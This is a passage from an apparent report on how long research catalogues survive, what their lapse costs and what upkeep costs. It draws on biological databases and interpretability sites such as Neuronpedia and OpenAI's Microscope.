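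Blair, Gwiazdowski and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases*, searched Google for 600 databases from a list that a standards body had started in 2007. They could open 315, but 49 of these held none of the nine kinds of data they were interested in. Of the remaining 266, only 139 were being updated in 2017, or 23% of the original 600. The method exaggerates the losses, because a database counted as missing if it had changed its name or if its name was too vague to search for. All the list's links were broken by the time of the study, and the standards body removed the list from its website in 2018.

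Friedrichs and Königs (2023), in *A web-based platform for the annotation and analysis of NAR-published databases*, checked by hand the 2,025 distinct databases on the list that *Nucleic Acids Research* maintains alongside its annual issue. They found about 75% available and note that this is far more favourable than Attwood's result. One likely reason is that the journal's editors regularly delete dead databases from the list, so an audit of the list leaves those out.

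Rigden and Fernández (2025) report in *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue* that they removed 319 outdated or discontinued entries in the most recent year of pruning, roughly 13% of the list. They added 96, which left 2,173. Some of the removed entries may have been dead for years before anyone checked, so 13% is not a yearly death rate. But the paper also describes acute funding problems at major, well-established databases during the year, which makes a database's age weaker evidence that it will last.

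### What the figures predict for interpretability

At Attwood's rate, a catalogue that is up to date today has a 68% chance of still being up to date in five years and 46% in ten. At the palaeontology rate, the five-year chance is about 50%. Someone who plans to build on an interpretability catalogue throughout a doctorate should therefore expect a substantial risk that upkeep will stop before they finish, and should download the data at the start.

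The owner of a catalogue can estimate its lifespan more accurately than these averages do. Imker sorted databases into four bands by how often other researchers cited them, and found that 80% of the most cited band were still available, compared with 44% of the least cited. But citations take years to build up, so a low count is weak evidence about a new catalogue. The end date of the funding is more informative. Imker cites a survey of more than 200 database providers in which over 90% had secured less than three years of funding. Staff contracts also matter. When Schultheiss and colleagues surveyed the people behind web services, 78% of the 274 who replied said that only students and researchers without permanent posts had developed their service.

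Interpretability's record looks worse than the biological rates would predict. Seven of the catalogues in the previous section's table opened between 2020 and 2024. If each had a 7.4% risk of lapsing each year, about five of the seven would still be maintained in December 2026. Only Neuronpedia clearly is, but three others are unconfirmed, so the number could be as high as four, which would be close to the prediction.

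Part of the shortfall may come from counting one-off releases as failures. OpenAI's viewers accompanied particular pieces of research, and the company may never have meant to update them. Databases computed from the Protein Data Bank, biology's shared archive of protein structures, are a useful comparison. One of them, DSSP, labels the coils and strands in each structure. Lange, Baakman and colleagues (2019) report in *Facilities that make the PDB data collection more powerful* that its maintainers had kept it going for 37 years. Programmers at two different institutes rewrote its software from scratch, around 1995 and again around 2009. A related collection, HSSP, had lasted 28 years.

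Computed catalogues can therefore last as long as curated ones, although Lange and colleagues deliberately chose survivors and note that many similar databases have disappeared. DSSP also has a growing source of data, which most interpretability catalogues lack. The archive was growing by about 200 structures a week, so there was always something new to compute and a reason to return. A catalogue of GPT-2 small is finished once its features have pages, and if researchers lose interest in the model, nobody has much reason to pay for the server.

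Building a catalogue has also become easier since most of these counts were made. Seelow (2026), in *The 24th annual Nucleic Acids Research Web Server Issue (2026)*, observes that "vibe coding", in which an AI model writes the software, has made it easier to create a working scientific website, while funding is dwindling. This could shorten the average catalogue's life, because more people will launch sites they can't support. Vibe coding could also make abandoned sites easier to repair. The older survival rates can't show which effect is stronger.

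Interpretability does not yet have enough catalogues to estimate a separate survival rate for the field. Even if Neuronpedia were known to be the only one of the seven still maintained, the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying share of maintained catalogues would run from under 1% to 58%. That range also assumes the seven cases are independent, but OpenAI launched four of them and could have ended several with a single decision. None of the seven is seven years old yet, so they can't show how likely a catalogue is to last ten years. A usable rate would require the dates each catalogue opened and last changed, including those still running, and the date each closed catalogue went offline.

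## Judging what a lapse destroys and which catalogues are worth keeping

If about half of all research catalogues lapse within ten years, funders cannot save every one, and some may not be worth saving. Which to keep depends on what readers lose when upkeep stops. They may be unable to check claims in old papers, or may trust outdated entries. Researchers may have to redo finished work, and the people who understood the data take other jobs. Biologists have measured the harm from outdated entries fairly well. Interpretability has less evidence, mostly about one vision model, InceptionV1.

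### Claims that readers can no longer check

In 2020 a team at OpenAI began Circuits, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The articles make claims about individual neurons in InceptionV1 and link to pages where readers can look at those neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first article, traced three circuits, meaning groups of neurons and the connections between them.

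A saved copy of the essay by Olah and colleagues prints the address behind each link, so a reader can count what the essay depends on. The first 28 of its 36 pages, which contain the whole argument, have 54 links to a "weight explorer", a set of pages on Google's storage service with one page per neuron. These links cover 30 different neurons. Another 32 links lead to Microscope, but only five open a particular neuron. The rest open a layer or the site's list of models. A reader would still have to open each link to learn whether it works.

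Three of the five neurons with Microscope links also have pages in the weight explorer. If Microscope alone disappeared, only two neurons, 3b:340 and 3a:136, would be left without a link. *Zoom In* depends much more on the weight explorer, a little-known folder of web pages, than on Microscope, the catalogue that OpenAI announced. But it is only one article, and it came out a month before Microscope launched, so later articles in the series may rely on Microscope more.

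The 30 neurons in the weight explorer belong to the three circuits, and readers could still check a good deal about each if every link stopped working.

| Claim in *Zoom In* | Neurons with links | What the model's weights show without the linked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Curve detectors build on simpler curve detectors in the layer before | 8 | Whether the weights between the two layers form a curve |
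| Dog heads facing left and right go through separate pathways that inhibit each other | 15 | Whether the connections between the pathways are negative |
| A car detector combines wheels and windows, and the next layer spreads the car signal over dog detectors | 7 | Which neurons have the strongest connections, and in which positions |

A reader cannot tell from the weights alone that a neuron detects wheels or dog heads. The reader also needs images, and has to make new ones if the old ones are gone.

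Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that neurons such as 3b:379 detect curves. When software adjusts an image to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, curves appear. The photographs that activate it most and the artificial drawings it responds to also contain curves. As a photograph gradually rotates, the neuron's response fades and the detector for the next angle takes over. The other three kinds come from the connections: the incoming weights amount to a procedure for finding curves, later neurons use the result to detect circles and spirals, and a copy with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. Others can repeat all seven because the model, InceptionV1, is public, although getting the photographs requires a copy of the ImageNet collection.

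Repeating them takes some care. Many of these neurons receive their input in two steps, with weights *W*₁ and *W*₂. Leaving out constants, the model computes *W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*x*) from an input *x*. The essay's pictures show the single product *W*₂*W*₁, which ignores the max(0, ·) between the steps. A note in the essay explains this, but a reader who missed it would look for the pictured weights in the model's files and not find them.

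The text of the essay was still online in December 2026, so readers could still check its claims if the linked pages were lost. But a check that takes seconds with those pages would probably take an experienced programmer hours or days without them. Readers who cannot program would have to take the claims on trust.

Old claims do need checking. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to re-examine the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that the Circuits team had missed because they can't be seen by looking at one neuron at a time. Gorton also found that some neurons that had seemed meaningless contribute to meaningful features.

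### Frozen entries that mislead

A frozen catalogue can do more harm than a missing one, because readers may not notice that it is out of date. Biologists have studied this problem in enrichment analysis, a routine way of interpreting experiments. An experiment might show that several hundred genes become more or less active in a disease. Software looks up each gene's functions and tests whether any appears in the list more often than expected by chance. The result depends on the genes' annotations, which are function terms like those on FlyBase's page for *white*.

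In *Impact of outdated gene annotations on pathway enrichment analysis*, Wadi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) compared old annotations with current ones, using material that included genes involved in glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They also surveyed about 3,900 publications from 2015 and found that 67% cited outdated software, which captured only 26% of the processes and pathways that current resources identified. One of the outdated tools was DAVID, a popular free website.

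The 26% figure describes omissions, so scientists who used an old tool probably missed real patterns more often than they reported false ones. Wadi and colleagues counted papers that cited the software, and some of those papers may have used it only for a minor point, so the survey can't show how many main conclusions would change with newer annotations.

Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*, measured the effect on a larger set of results. The Gene Ontology is the standard vocabulary for what genes do. The team took gene lists from 104 analyses, which covered 92 diseases and more than 23,000 human samples, and ran the same test on each list with versions of the vocabulary and annotations from 2004 to 2015. To compare two sets of results, *A* and *B*, they used the Jaccard index:

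J(*A*, *B*) = (terms in both *A* and *B*) / (terms in either *A* or *B*)

The index is 1 when the results are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. With the vocabulary held at its January 2015 version, annotations from 2010 or earlier gave a median index between 0.038 and 0.1 against the 2015 results. Two sets of 100 terms each with an index of 0.1 would share only about 18 terms.

This happened with influenza. Scientists have known since 1981 that infected people produce interferon-gamma, which switches on other genes, so the function "response to interferon-gamma" should appear in any good analysis of the disease. The Gene Ontology had no such term until March 2008. As late as 2011, only 15 human genes had the label, and two of them were among the 967 genes on Tomczak's influenza list. If there are about 20,000 human genes, a random list of 967 would include at least two of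 the 15 about 16% of the time, so two matches are no evidence of a link. By 2012, after a surge of research on the 2009 pandemic, 87 genes had the label, and the same experimental data gave a statistically significant result.

In this case, independent evidence suggests that the newer answer is better. The cancer results are harder to interpret because individual terms repeatedly moved in and out of significance from one year's version to the next. Continued upkeep therefore doesn't guarantee stable results, which is another reason to keep old releases. A smaller study, *Re-Annotation Is an Essential Step in Systems Biology Modeling of Functional Genomics*, updated the annotations for one set of gene-activity measurements and found a similar sensitivity, with only two of the ten most significant pathways staying the same.

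A resource that has stopped being updated can recover. DAVID's maintainers rebuilt its gene system in 2021 and, according to *DAVID* (2022), raised the number of organisms and other taxonomic groups it covered from 17,399 to 55,464. But nobody can correct all the analyses that people ran while it was out of date.

Interpretability catalogues are less exposed to this problem in one respect. A neuron in GPT-2 small has the same weights today as in 2019, so a list of the passages that activate it stays correct. The written explanations are more likely to become outdated, since newer language models may write better ones, and readers of a frozen site would see only the old text. Interpretability has no count comparable to the one by Wadi and colleagues, so we don't know how many papers have relied on poor or outdated labels.

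### Repeated work and lost expertise

At least three people have separately recomputed pictures of InceptionV1's neurons. Besides Gorton and the developer of the Hugging Face microscope, Shin, in *Feature Visualization*, built an interactive site with pictures of more than 1,500 units. Microscope's decline does not explain all of this work. Shin set out to reproduce a technique from a 2017 paper, and people often redo such work to learn how to do it.

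This repetition takes a modest amount of computing time. If a full set of pictures takes 300 GPU hours, five groups that each make their own use 1,500 hours, 1,200 more than if they had shared one copy. Inconsistency is probably the bigger problem. Each group chooses its own software settings and photographs, so two researchers discussing the same neuron may be looking at different pictures of it.

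Lost expertise is the hardest harm to measure. Olah and colleagues wrote that their conclusions rested on thousands of hours of studying individual neurons. Some of that knowledge is in the articles. For example, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* groups the neurons in those layers by what they do. *Curve Detectors* focuses part of its analysis on one neuron, 3b:379, because some of the experiments required considerable manual labour. Rebuilding the pictures would not reproduce the grouping or the manual work, but both will survive as long as the articles do. The articles are less likely to record dead ends, such as neurons the team examined but could not explain.

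In biology, the share of manual work in a catalogue roughly indicates how much it depends on people. Tomczak and colleagues report that in January 2015 programs had assigned 57% of human gene annotations without human judgement. People had assigned the other 43%, which scientists generally consider better. If the curators left, the programs could keep adding annotations, so the catalogue might still grow even though no one was adding the better manual ones.

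### The value of secure custody

Few studies have tried to measure what research gains from a reliable custodian. The best evidence concerns biological materials such as cell lines, which laboratories traditionally passed to one another on request. This informal exchange was unreliable. MIT News' *How research goes viral* describes how, from the 1960s to the 1990s, dozens of supposedly different cell lines were contaminated with HeLa cells, which all came from one patient. Biological resource centres were set up to avoid such mistakes. They test the materials they receive, preserve them and send them to any qualified scientist.

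Centres tend to acquire the materials behind important discoveries, so papers whose materials are in a centre would have more citations anyway, and comparing them with other papers isn't enough. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, avoided this problem by finding three collections that moved for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. The Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering gave up theirs in the early 1980s because of institution-wide funding pressure, and the third moved in 1994 when the scientist in charge changed jobs. All three went to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre in the world.

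The economists matched 108 papers that described these materials with 108 similar papers from the same journals, and followed the citations to both groups up to 2001. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group after the move with the change in the other over the same period. In simplified form, the expected number of citations to paper *i* in year *t* is

E[*C*ᵢₜ] = exp(*a*ᵢ + *b*ₜ + *d*ₐ + *ψD*ᵢₜ).

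Here *a*ᵢ accounts for how citable the paper is in general, *b*ₜ for the calendar year and *d*ₐ for the paper's age. *D*ᵢₜ is 1 once the material is available from the centre and 0 before. The effect of the move is exp(*ψ*) − 1, the proportion by which citations exceed what the other terms predict. A separate term, omitted here, covers the three years around the move.

Furman and Stern estimated an increase in citations of between 57% and 135%, depending on the version of the model, with 125% in the main version. The estimate fell to about 68% when they allowed the papers with transferred materials to follow their own trend over time. Citations had not been clearly rising before the transfers, which supports the view that the transfers caused the increase. The effect grew from about 40% in the first years to more than 125% after ten years.

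Furman and Stern tested whether scientists had simply switched from citing one paper to citing another. Switching would have lowered citations to closely related papers by the same researchers, but those citations rose as well. The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time also rose by 98%.

By their rough estimate, adding a material to a centre cost at most about $10,000 and brought 10 to 41 extra citations over five years, or roughly $240 to $1,000 per citation. Funding new research cost about $2,900 per citation, even at a leading biology department. Citations are an imperfect measure of scientific value, and the $10,000 may not include the cost of storing a material for decades. Even so, preservation would have to be several times more expensive than estimated for new research to produce more citations per dollar.

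These results don't transfer directly to websites. The materials were publicly available before they moved, so the study measures the benefit of a better custodian, not the effect of losing a collection. Cells also die and become contaminated, whereas data files can be copied exactly, so moving an interpretability catalogue to a secure host would probably have a smaller effect. Certification seems to be the most relevant part. Readers of a neuron page need to know which version of the model it describes, and they have more reason to trust an established custodian on that than an anonymous copy.

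### The case for short-lived catalogues

Biology's experience may also be a misleading guide for interpretability because what biologists study lasts longer. Fruit flies have had the gene *white* for as long as genetics has existed, and they will still have it when today's databases have gone. A language model can lose most of its users within a few years. The units that researchers study also change, as when Neuronpedia moved from neurons to features. Training another autoencoder on the same layer produces another set of features, which needs its own pages.

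In 2024 Neuronpedia's founders, Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom, wrote that the site would be doing well if it kept making itself obsolete. On this view, a catalogue is more like laboratory equipment than a library, and money for keeping old pages online would be better spent on the next tool.

Later research may also discredit a catalogue's contents. Many of Microscope's pages centred on synthetic images, which researchers call feature visualisations. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that such images can be completely unrelated to what a neuron does with ordinary photographs. They took a unit *F* in InceptionV1 that responds to feathers and a unit *D* that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. They wired these into a new unit:

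*A* = max(0, *D* − *kE*) + max(0, *F* − *k*(1 − *E*)), where *k* is a very large number.

*A* behaves like the feather unit on photographs, where the first part is zero, and like the doughnut unit on synthetic images, where the second part is zero. Anyone who looked up *A* in a catalogue of synthetic images would see a doughnut and wrongly conclude that *A* responds to doughnuts in photographs. When the team made this change to every unit in the last layer, the model's accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

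Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary models that, like those in Microscope, nobody had tampered with. They found that synthetic images and photographs of the same thing activate largely different units as the network processes them. They concluded that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images, though they still consider it a useful tool.

This weakens the case for making more such pictures, but it is a reason to keep the old ones. Researchers based published claims on them, and anyone checking which claims were mistaken needs to see the same pictures. Microscope's pages also included photographs, to which this criticism does not apply. As for obsolescence, Lin and Bloom were mainly describing tools, and the data behind an answer can be worth keeping after the display used to test the hypothesis is no longer needed.

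Some models have also stayed in use for much longer than their performance would suggest. More than a decade after InceptionV1 won its contest, Bozoukov (2025) was still using it in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* to study why similar features gather in the same branch of a network. The Circuits team had left that question open for the later layers. Language researchers have likewise kept using GPT-2 small. Researchers return to such models because they are small and public, and because there is earlier work to compare with. A catalogue is part of that earlier work, so having one may help keep a model in use.

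The value of keeping a catalogue of an old model depends largely on whether different models learn the same features. Olah and colleagues proposed that they do, and imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that would hold across models. If they are right, a page about an old model also helps readers understand new ones and could stay useful for decades. Otherwise, they wrote, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". The team had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several vision models, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, but called its evidence anecdotal. The argument is weaker for a feature that one autoencoder found in one layer of a language model, because simple visual features are the most likely to recur across models.

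### What outsiders can rebuild

The strongest argument for letting an interpretability catalogue lapse is that someone can compute it again. This argument works well for Microscope's pictures, since the models are public and OpenAI put the work at hundreds of GPU hours. Keeping such pages online for decades could cost more than rebuilding them. However, the person who needs them is often a student or a reader checking one claim, who will probably give up rather than rebuild a catalogue.

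Rebuilding works less well for explanations that a language model wrote. GPT-4, which explained GPT-2's neurons, was available only through OpenAI, so outsiders cannot repeat the procedure once the company withdraws the model. A newer model could write new and perhaps better explanations, but they would be of little use to someone checking a paper that had analysed the originals.

Explanations written by people cannot be recomputed. Replacing the thousands on Neuronpedia would require asking its users to volunteer the same effort again. The files are also tiny, so there is no good financial reason to lose them.

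Outsiders cannot rebuild the catalogue of a closed model. If OpenAI's viewer for GPT-4 features and its data went offline, readers would have to take any claim about those features on trust from people who had seen them. OpenAI could rebuild the pages, but only while it kept the old model and had staff willing to do the work. Catalogues of closed models therefore most need copies, even though catalogues of small public models attract more users and get copied more.

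### Whether to maintain, freeze or drop a catalogue

An owner or funder can reach a reasonable decision by answering three questions.

1. **Does anyone still need it?** Look for recent papers that link to its entries or use its data. Low use so far is weak evidence that a catalogue is worthless. Furman and Stern found that transfer to a resource centre helped papers in the middle of the citation ranking more than those in the top quarter. They also describe a bacterium from a hot spring in Yellowstone that had no practical use when a centre took it in. More than 15 years later it became essential to a standard method for copying DNA.
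2. **Will the entries become wrong if nobody updates them?** Gene functions will, as the influenza case shows. A list of the photographs that most activate a neuron will not.
3. **Could an outsider rebuild it from public material?** If not, copy the files to a second organisation before deciding anything else.

A catalogue deserves continued maintenance if people need it and its entries go stale. If people need it but its entries do not go stale, the owner can freeze it, put the date of the last update on every page and keep the links working. If hardly anybody needs it, the owner can take down the website and store the files.

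| Example | Still needed? | Goes stale? | Can outsiders rebuild it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyBase's gene pages | Yes | Yes | Only by rereading the literature | Maintain |
| Microscope's InceptionV1 pages | Yes, to check old claims | Very little | Yes, with somewhat different pictures | Freeze, or redirect the links to a rebuilt site |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 feature pages | Uncertain | Very little | No | Copy the files, then freeze |
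| A display for testing one hypothesis | No, once researchers settle the question | Not applicable | Usually | Store the data and drop the display |

For a large catalogue, it may be better to decide separately whether to keep each part. Neuronpedia, for example, could stop running an old model on visitors' text, because this is expensive and the results can be reproduced. It could still keep the explanations that its users wrote, which cost little to store and can't be replaced.

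## Working out what upkeep costs

Few catalogue owners have published their yearly upkeep costs. Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin, published a budget in early 2024, when the site had one full-time worker and covered one small model. Biological databases cost many times more to run, mainly because they pay experts to read papers.

### Neuronpedia's 2024 request

Lin asked for $250,000, split across four budget lines, to run the site for a year. The appeal, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, was on Manifund, a website where donors and small grantmakers choose projects to fund.

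| Line | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Federal, state and local taxes | $7,500 | $90,000 |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 | $36,000–60,000 |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 | $36,000 |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–7,000 | $60,000–84,000 |
| Total | $20,500 | $246,000 |

Living costs were the amount left after the other budget lines, so they fall when the server bill rises. The last three lines therefore always total $13,000 a month, or $156,000 a year. Adding tax brings the total to $246,000, and the missing $4,000 is presumably due to rounding.

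Tax is the largest item because the grant would have been Lin's personal income. The $90,000 is 36% of the full $250,000, the same as if the whole grant were salary. Self-employed people can normally deduct business costs such as servers before calculating their tax, so the actual bill would probably have been lower.

Tax and living costs, which together pay for one engineer, come to between $150,000 and $174,000, or 61% to 71% of the total. This understates the labour, because Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding, design, bug fixing and correspondence. The same work would take nearly two people on normal hours. Lin described $250,000 as close to the minimum and $500,000 as ideal.

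### A budget with every line

The request has no separate lines for storage, curation or user support, and nothing for closing the site. A fuller budget can combine Lin's figures with costs that similar projects have published.

The low figure for staff is $90,000, which the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for one year of work on an interpretability code library, according to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026). The high figure is the $174,000 from Lin's request.

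**Servers.** Compiler Explorer, a free website that shows programmers how their code translates into machine instructions, cost about $3,100 a month in 2025, or $37,000 a year. It handled around 8 million compilations a month. Like Neuronpedia, it is open to the public and runs computations on request, but the figure excludes wages and the site doesn't run language models.

**Live computation.** *How to deploy an AI* put the price of renting a GPU in November 2025 at about 2 cents an hour per gigabyte of its memory. A model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needed 20 to 30 gigabytes. Keeping 25 gigabytes running all year costs

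25 × $0.02 × 8,760 hours = $4,380.

A model with 70 billion parameters costs at least $24,500 a year to run. It needs about 140 gigabytes to hold its parameters at the usual two bytes each, plus working memory. Some of the cheapest GPUs belong to private individuals and are less reliable, so a public site may have to pay more.

Cloud storage typically costs around 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Two copies of Neuronpedia's 5 terabytes would cost about $2,400 a year, plus charges for downloads.

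**Curation and user support.** Lin's $36,000 for contractors has to cover both, and the table divides it equally for want of better evidence.

Before publishing Neuronpedia's code in 2025, Lin put most major changes on hold for two months to clean up and document it. Closing a catalogue in an orderly way takes much the same work. Two months of an engineer's pay and ten years of storage for one copy cost $27,000 to $41,000, which an owner could set aside over five years.

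| Line | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: one engineer | $90,000 | $174,000 |
| Servers | $37,000 | $37,000 |
| Live computation | $4,400 (one 7-billion model) | $29,000 (a 70-billion model as well) |
| Storage | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Curation | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| User support | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Reserve for closing | $5,400 | $8,200 |
| Total per year | About $175,000 | About $287,000 |

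People account for just over 70% of either total. Switching off the live models would save only 3% to 10%. The saving would be larger on a busy site with many models, since each GPU can serve a limited number of visitors at once. Neuronpedia limits this computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) gives a default limit of 120 requests per user per hour for a tool that translates a model's internal activity into English.

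### Neuronpedia's funding since 2023

Neuronpedia's first outside money was $2,500 in July 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*. Austin Chen of Manifund gave it for work Lin had already done, and estimated that the same work would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 on the open market. Lin also won a grant of about $25,000 that year. In Neuronpedia's announcement of its word game, Lin reported having spent personal money on servers and other bills, and wrote that a three-month grant would soon run out.

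By February 9, 2024, Lin had spent all the grants and was paying for the site personally. A few days earlier, Lin had applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and to a grant programme at OpenAI. The Long-Term Future Fund approved the application, and Manifund lists OpenAI's programme, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among later donors. In autumn 2026, Neuronpedia's home page also named Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation.

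Lin has since closed the 2024 appeal as out of date, and there seems to be no public budget to replace it. The publicly known amounts are small. Manifund's *Neel Nanda*, a list of grants recommended by the creator of Neuroscope, includes $6,800 for Decode Research, which now runs Neuronpedia. That would have covered ten days of the 2024 budget. Another grant, described in Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, paid only for computing. The team planned 40 million labelled feature pages and expected to keep none of the money. It had agreed the amount with the funder in advance and did not publish it.

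The current site almost certainly costs more than $250,000 a year. It covered one model at the time of the request and 40 in autumn 2026, including one with 70 billion parameters, and it was still publishing updates in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* on October 15, 2026. It also depends on very few people. Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects* shows that when Nanda funded the $6,800 grant, Nanda regretted that Curt Tigges, the team member with the main research background, was leaving. David Chanin, who applied for that grant, took over much of the research side. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) thanked outside developers whose software the site now runs on and whose time doesn't appear in any Neuronpedia budget.

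### Why biological databases cost more

In 2016 the US National Human Genome Research Institute spent $17.6 million on five model organism databases, including FlyBase, and was planning cuts (Nature News, *Funding for model-organism databases in trouble*, 2016). The article does not give each database's share, but an equal split would have been $3.5 million each, 14 times Neuronpedia's request. TAIR is harder to compare because *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* gives the breakdown of its subscription income in percentages.

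| Resource | Annual total | Main expense |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, 2024 | $250,000 requested | One engineer |
| Five databases for yeast, fly, worm, zebrafish and mouse, 2016 | $17.6 million | Curators |
| FlyBase, 2016 | Part of the $17.6 million; $3.5 million if the shares were equal | Curators |
| TAIR | No comparable figure | Curators |

Curators are expensive because their work grows with the literature. *Funding knowledgebases* (Gabella, Durinx and Appel, 2018) reports that UniProt's curators read or evaluate 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year and fully curate about 8,000. UniProt's whole budget is about €15 million, which works out at €214 to €300 for each paper they read or evaluate, or nearly €1,900 for each one they fully curate.

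Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated the cost of curators' work at EcoCyc, a database about the bacterium *E. coli*. Karp divided the cost of five years of curators' pay and management, $2.1 million, by the 9,606 papers they had added, and got $219 a paper. This excludes software, the website and user support, and it is lower because one of the curators worked in Mexico, where costs are lower. Karp estimated about $320 a paper if all the work had been done at an American university. Karp works on EcoCyc and was answering officials who thought curation too expensive, but the method is simple enough to repeat at any database.

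Karp estimates that the research behind a typical paper costs $250,000, so curating the paper adds less than 0.1%. But curating thousands of papers for a database is still a large expense for whoever has to pay it.

Interpretability catalogues can't work this way. Spending one minute on each of the 40 million pages that Decode Research planned would take one person more than 300 years of full-time work. Volunteers can't cover that many pages either, although about half of the explanations that Neuronpedia's users wrote scored higher than GPT-4's. In biology, *Crowd-sourcing and author submission as alternatives to professional curation* found very low participation when databases appealed to the general public. Asking researchers to enter results from their own papers worked better, but they are usually paid scientists, so much of the cost moves to their employers.

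Neuronpedia's staff therefore pay for computing instead of curators. When they want better labels, they run a newer model, as they did in November 2025 for many of the features in Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 models, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. The cost is the number of features times the price per label. At illustrative prices of a tenth of a cent and one cent per label, 40 million labels would cost $40,000 and $400,000. Lin and Chanin note that labels can be expensive with the best models and that scoring them costs even more, which may be why so many explanations on the site have no score.

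### Why upkeep is hard to fund

Upkeep can be worth far more than it costs even when no user would pay for it. Suppose a catalogue costs $250,000 a year and saves each of 2,000 researchers $500 worth of time. The total benefit is $1 million, four times the cost, but no researcher would pay more than $500, and if the site is free, none of them has to pay at all. Real ratios may be higher. *Biocuration* cites a survey that valued the benefits of one institute's biological databases at more than 20 times the institute's direct operating costs.

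Funding agencies face the same problem as individual researchers. In 2016 the genome institute alone funded the five databases, although scientists worldwide used them, including many funded by other parts of the National Institutes of Health. Valentina Di Francesco, a programme director at the institute, told Nature News that the databases needed better support from the wider scientific community and that the institute could not afford to provide it.

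The usual alternative is a research grant. Gabella and colleagues, who work at an institute that helps run UniProt, point out that these grants last three to five years and that reviewers judge databases as if they were research projects. Reviewers reward novelty, so database staff add new features to win a renewal, and those features need upkeep too. A database may also lose funding to a project that depends on it. Competition has some value because it makes owners show that people still use what they maintain, but a resource can be heavily used and have nothing new to propose.

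Grants in interpretability have often been even shorter. Lin's early grant lasted three months. Nanda's list also includes $13,000 in bridge funding to cover a gap between grants for TransformerLens. That would have paid the library's maintainer for less than two months at $90,000 a year.

Gabella and colleagues propose that funders set aside a fixed share of their research budgets for databases. They estimate that less than 1% of life-science research grants would pay for all the core databases in the world. When they wrote, no funder had adopted the scheme for knowledgebases. The scheme would require many agencies to agree on which databases count as core.

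### Whether AI makes upkeep cheaper

AI has cut the time that some curation takes, but there is no public evidence yet that it has reduced any catalogue's annual budget.

The clearest measurement is in *GOFlowLLM*, a January 2026 paper about microRNAs, short molecules that silence genes. A language model follows a flowchart to extract the microRNA, the gene it targets and how the silencing works, and gives its reasoning. Four curators who reviewed its output needed 5 to 10 minutes per paper, down from about 30. They could usually judge the output from the model's reasoning without opening the paper, though this could make it harder to notice something the model left out. The model chose the right vocabulary term 90% of the time but identified the target gene correctly only about 75% of the time. The Gene Ontology doesn't accept such entries without manual review, so curators still have to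 spend some time on them.

At the Immune Epitope Database, which records the parts of molecules that the immune system recognises, curators spent an average of 0.9 days on each paper in 2024. *Curation at Scale with EPITOME* estimates that half of this time went on data entry, a fifth on checking and correction, and the rest on reading. If AI did all the data entry perfectly and nothing else changed, each paper would still take almost half a day. Other teams could not measure a saving. *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease* (2025) reports a substantial improvement in efficiency, but only as the team's subjective impression.

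Faster curation may not reduce budgets. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* (2026) describes a small number of curators who face chronic underfunding and an exponentially growing literature. They would probably spend any time they saved on the backlog. Some databases also need the savings just to maintain their current level of work. *Characterization and automated classification of sentences in the biomedical literature* (2025), which tested AI models on curation for the worm database WormBase, gives falling funding as the reason to automate.

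AI has had a clearer effect on the cost of building a website. In 2025 Lin gave an AI coding tool a single prompt, and it built a working app from Neuronpedia's components unaided. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna wrote in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool often took "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They added that these tools were hard to find and badly organised, and launched a directory to sort them, which also needs maintenance.

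Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, described a new program for running Neuronpedia's models, also built with AI assistance, that handles over 40 times as much work as a standard library on some large models. The team checked the program's output on more than 50 models and plans to repeat the checks. Lin did not report lower costs. The team planned to use the extra speed to raise users' limits and host larger models.

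In the model budget above, halving the engineer's hours would save 26% to 30% of the total. It is uncertain whether AI can halve the hours spent on upkeep, because somebody still has to check the code and answer users. Lin and Chanin now ask volunteers not to paste a task into an AI tool and send back whatever it produces. A rebuilt site also needs the same storage and GPUs as the old one.

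## Replacing a lost grant with subscriptions: TAIR

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) lost its main grant and has kept its curators working by charging users. It covers *Arabidopsis thaliana*, biologists' standard laboratory plant, which is small and has a short life cycle. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for almost all of TAIR from 1999 to August 2013. Subscriptions have paid for most of it since 2014, but its curators now process fewer papers than they did at the peak of NSF funding.

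### Four years' notice

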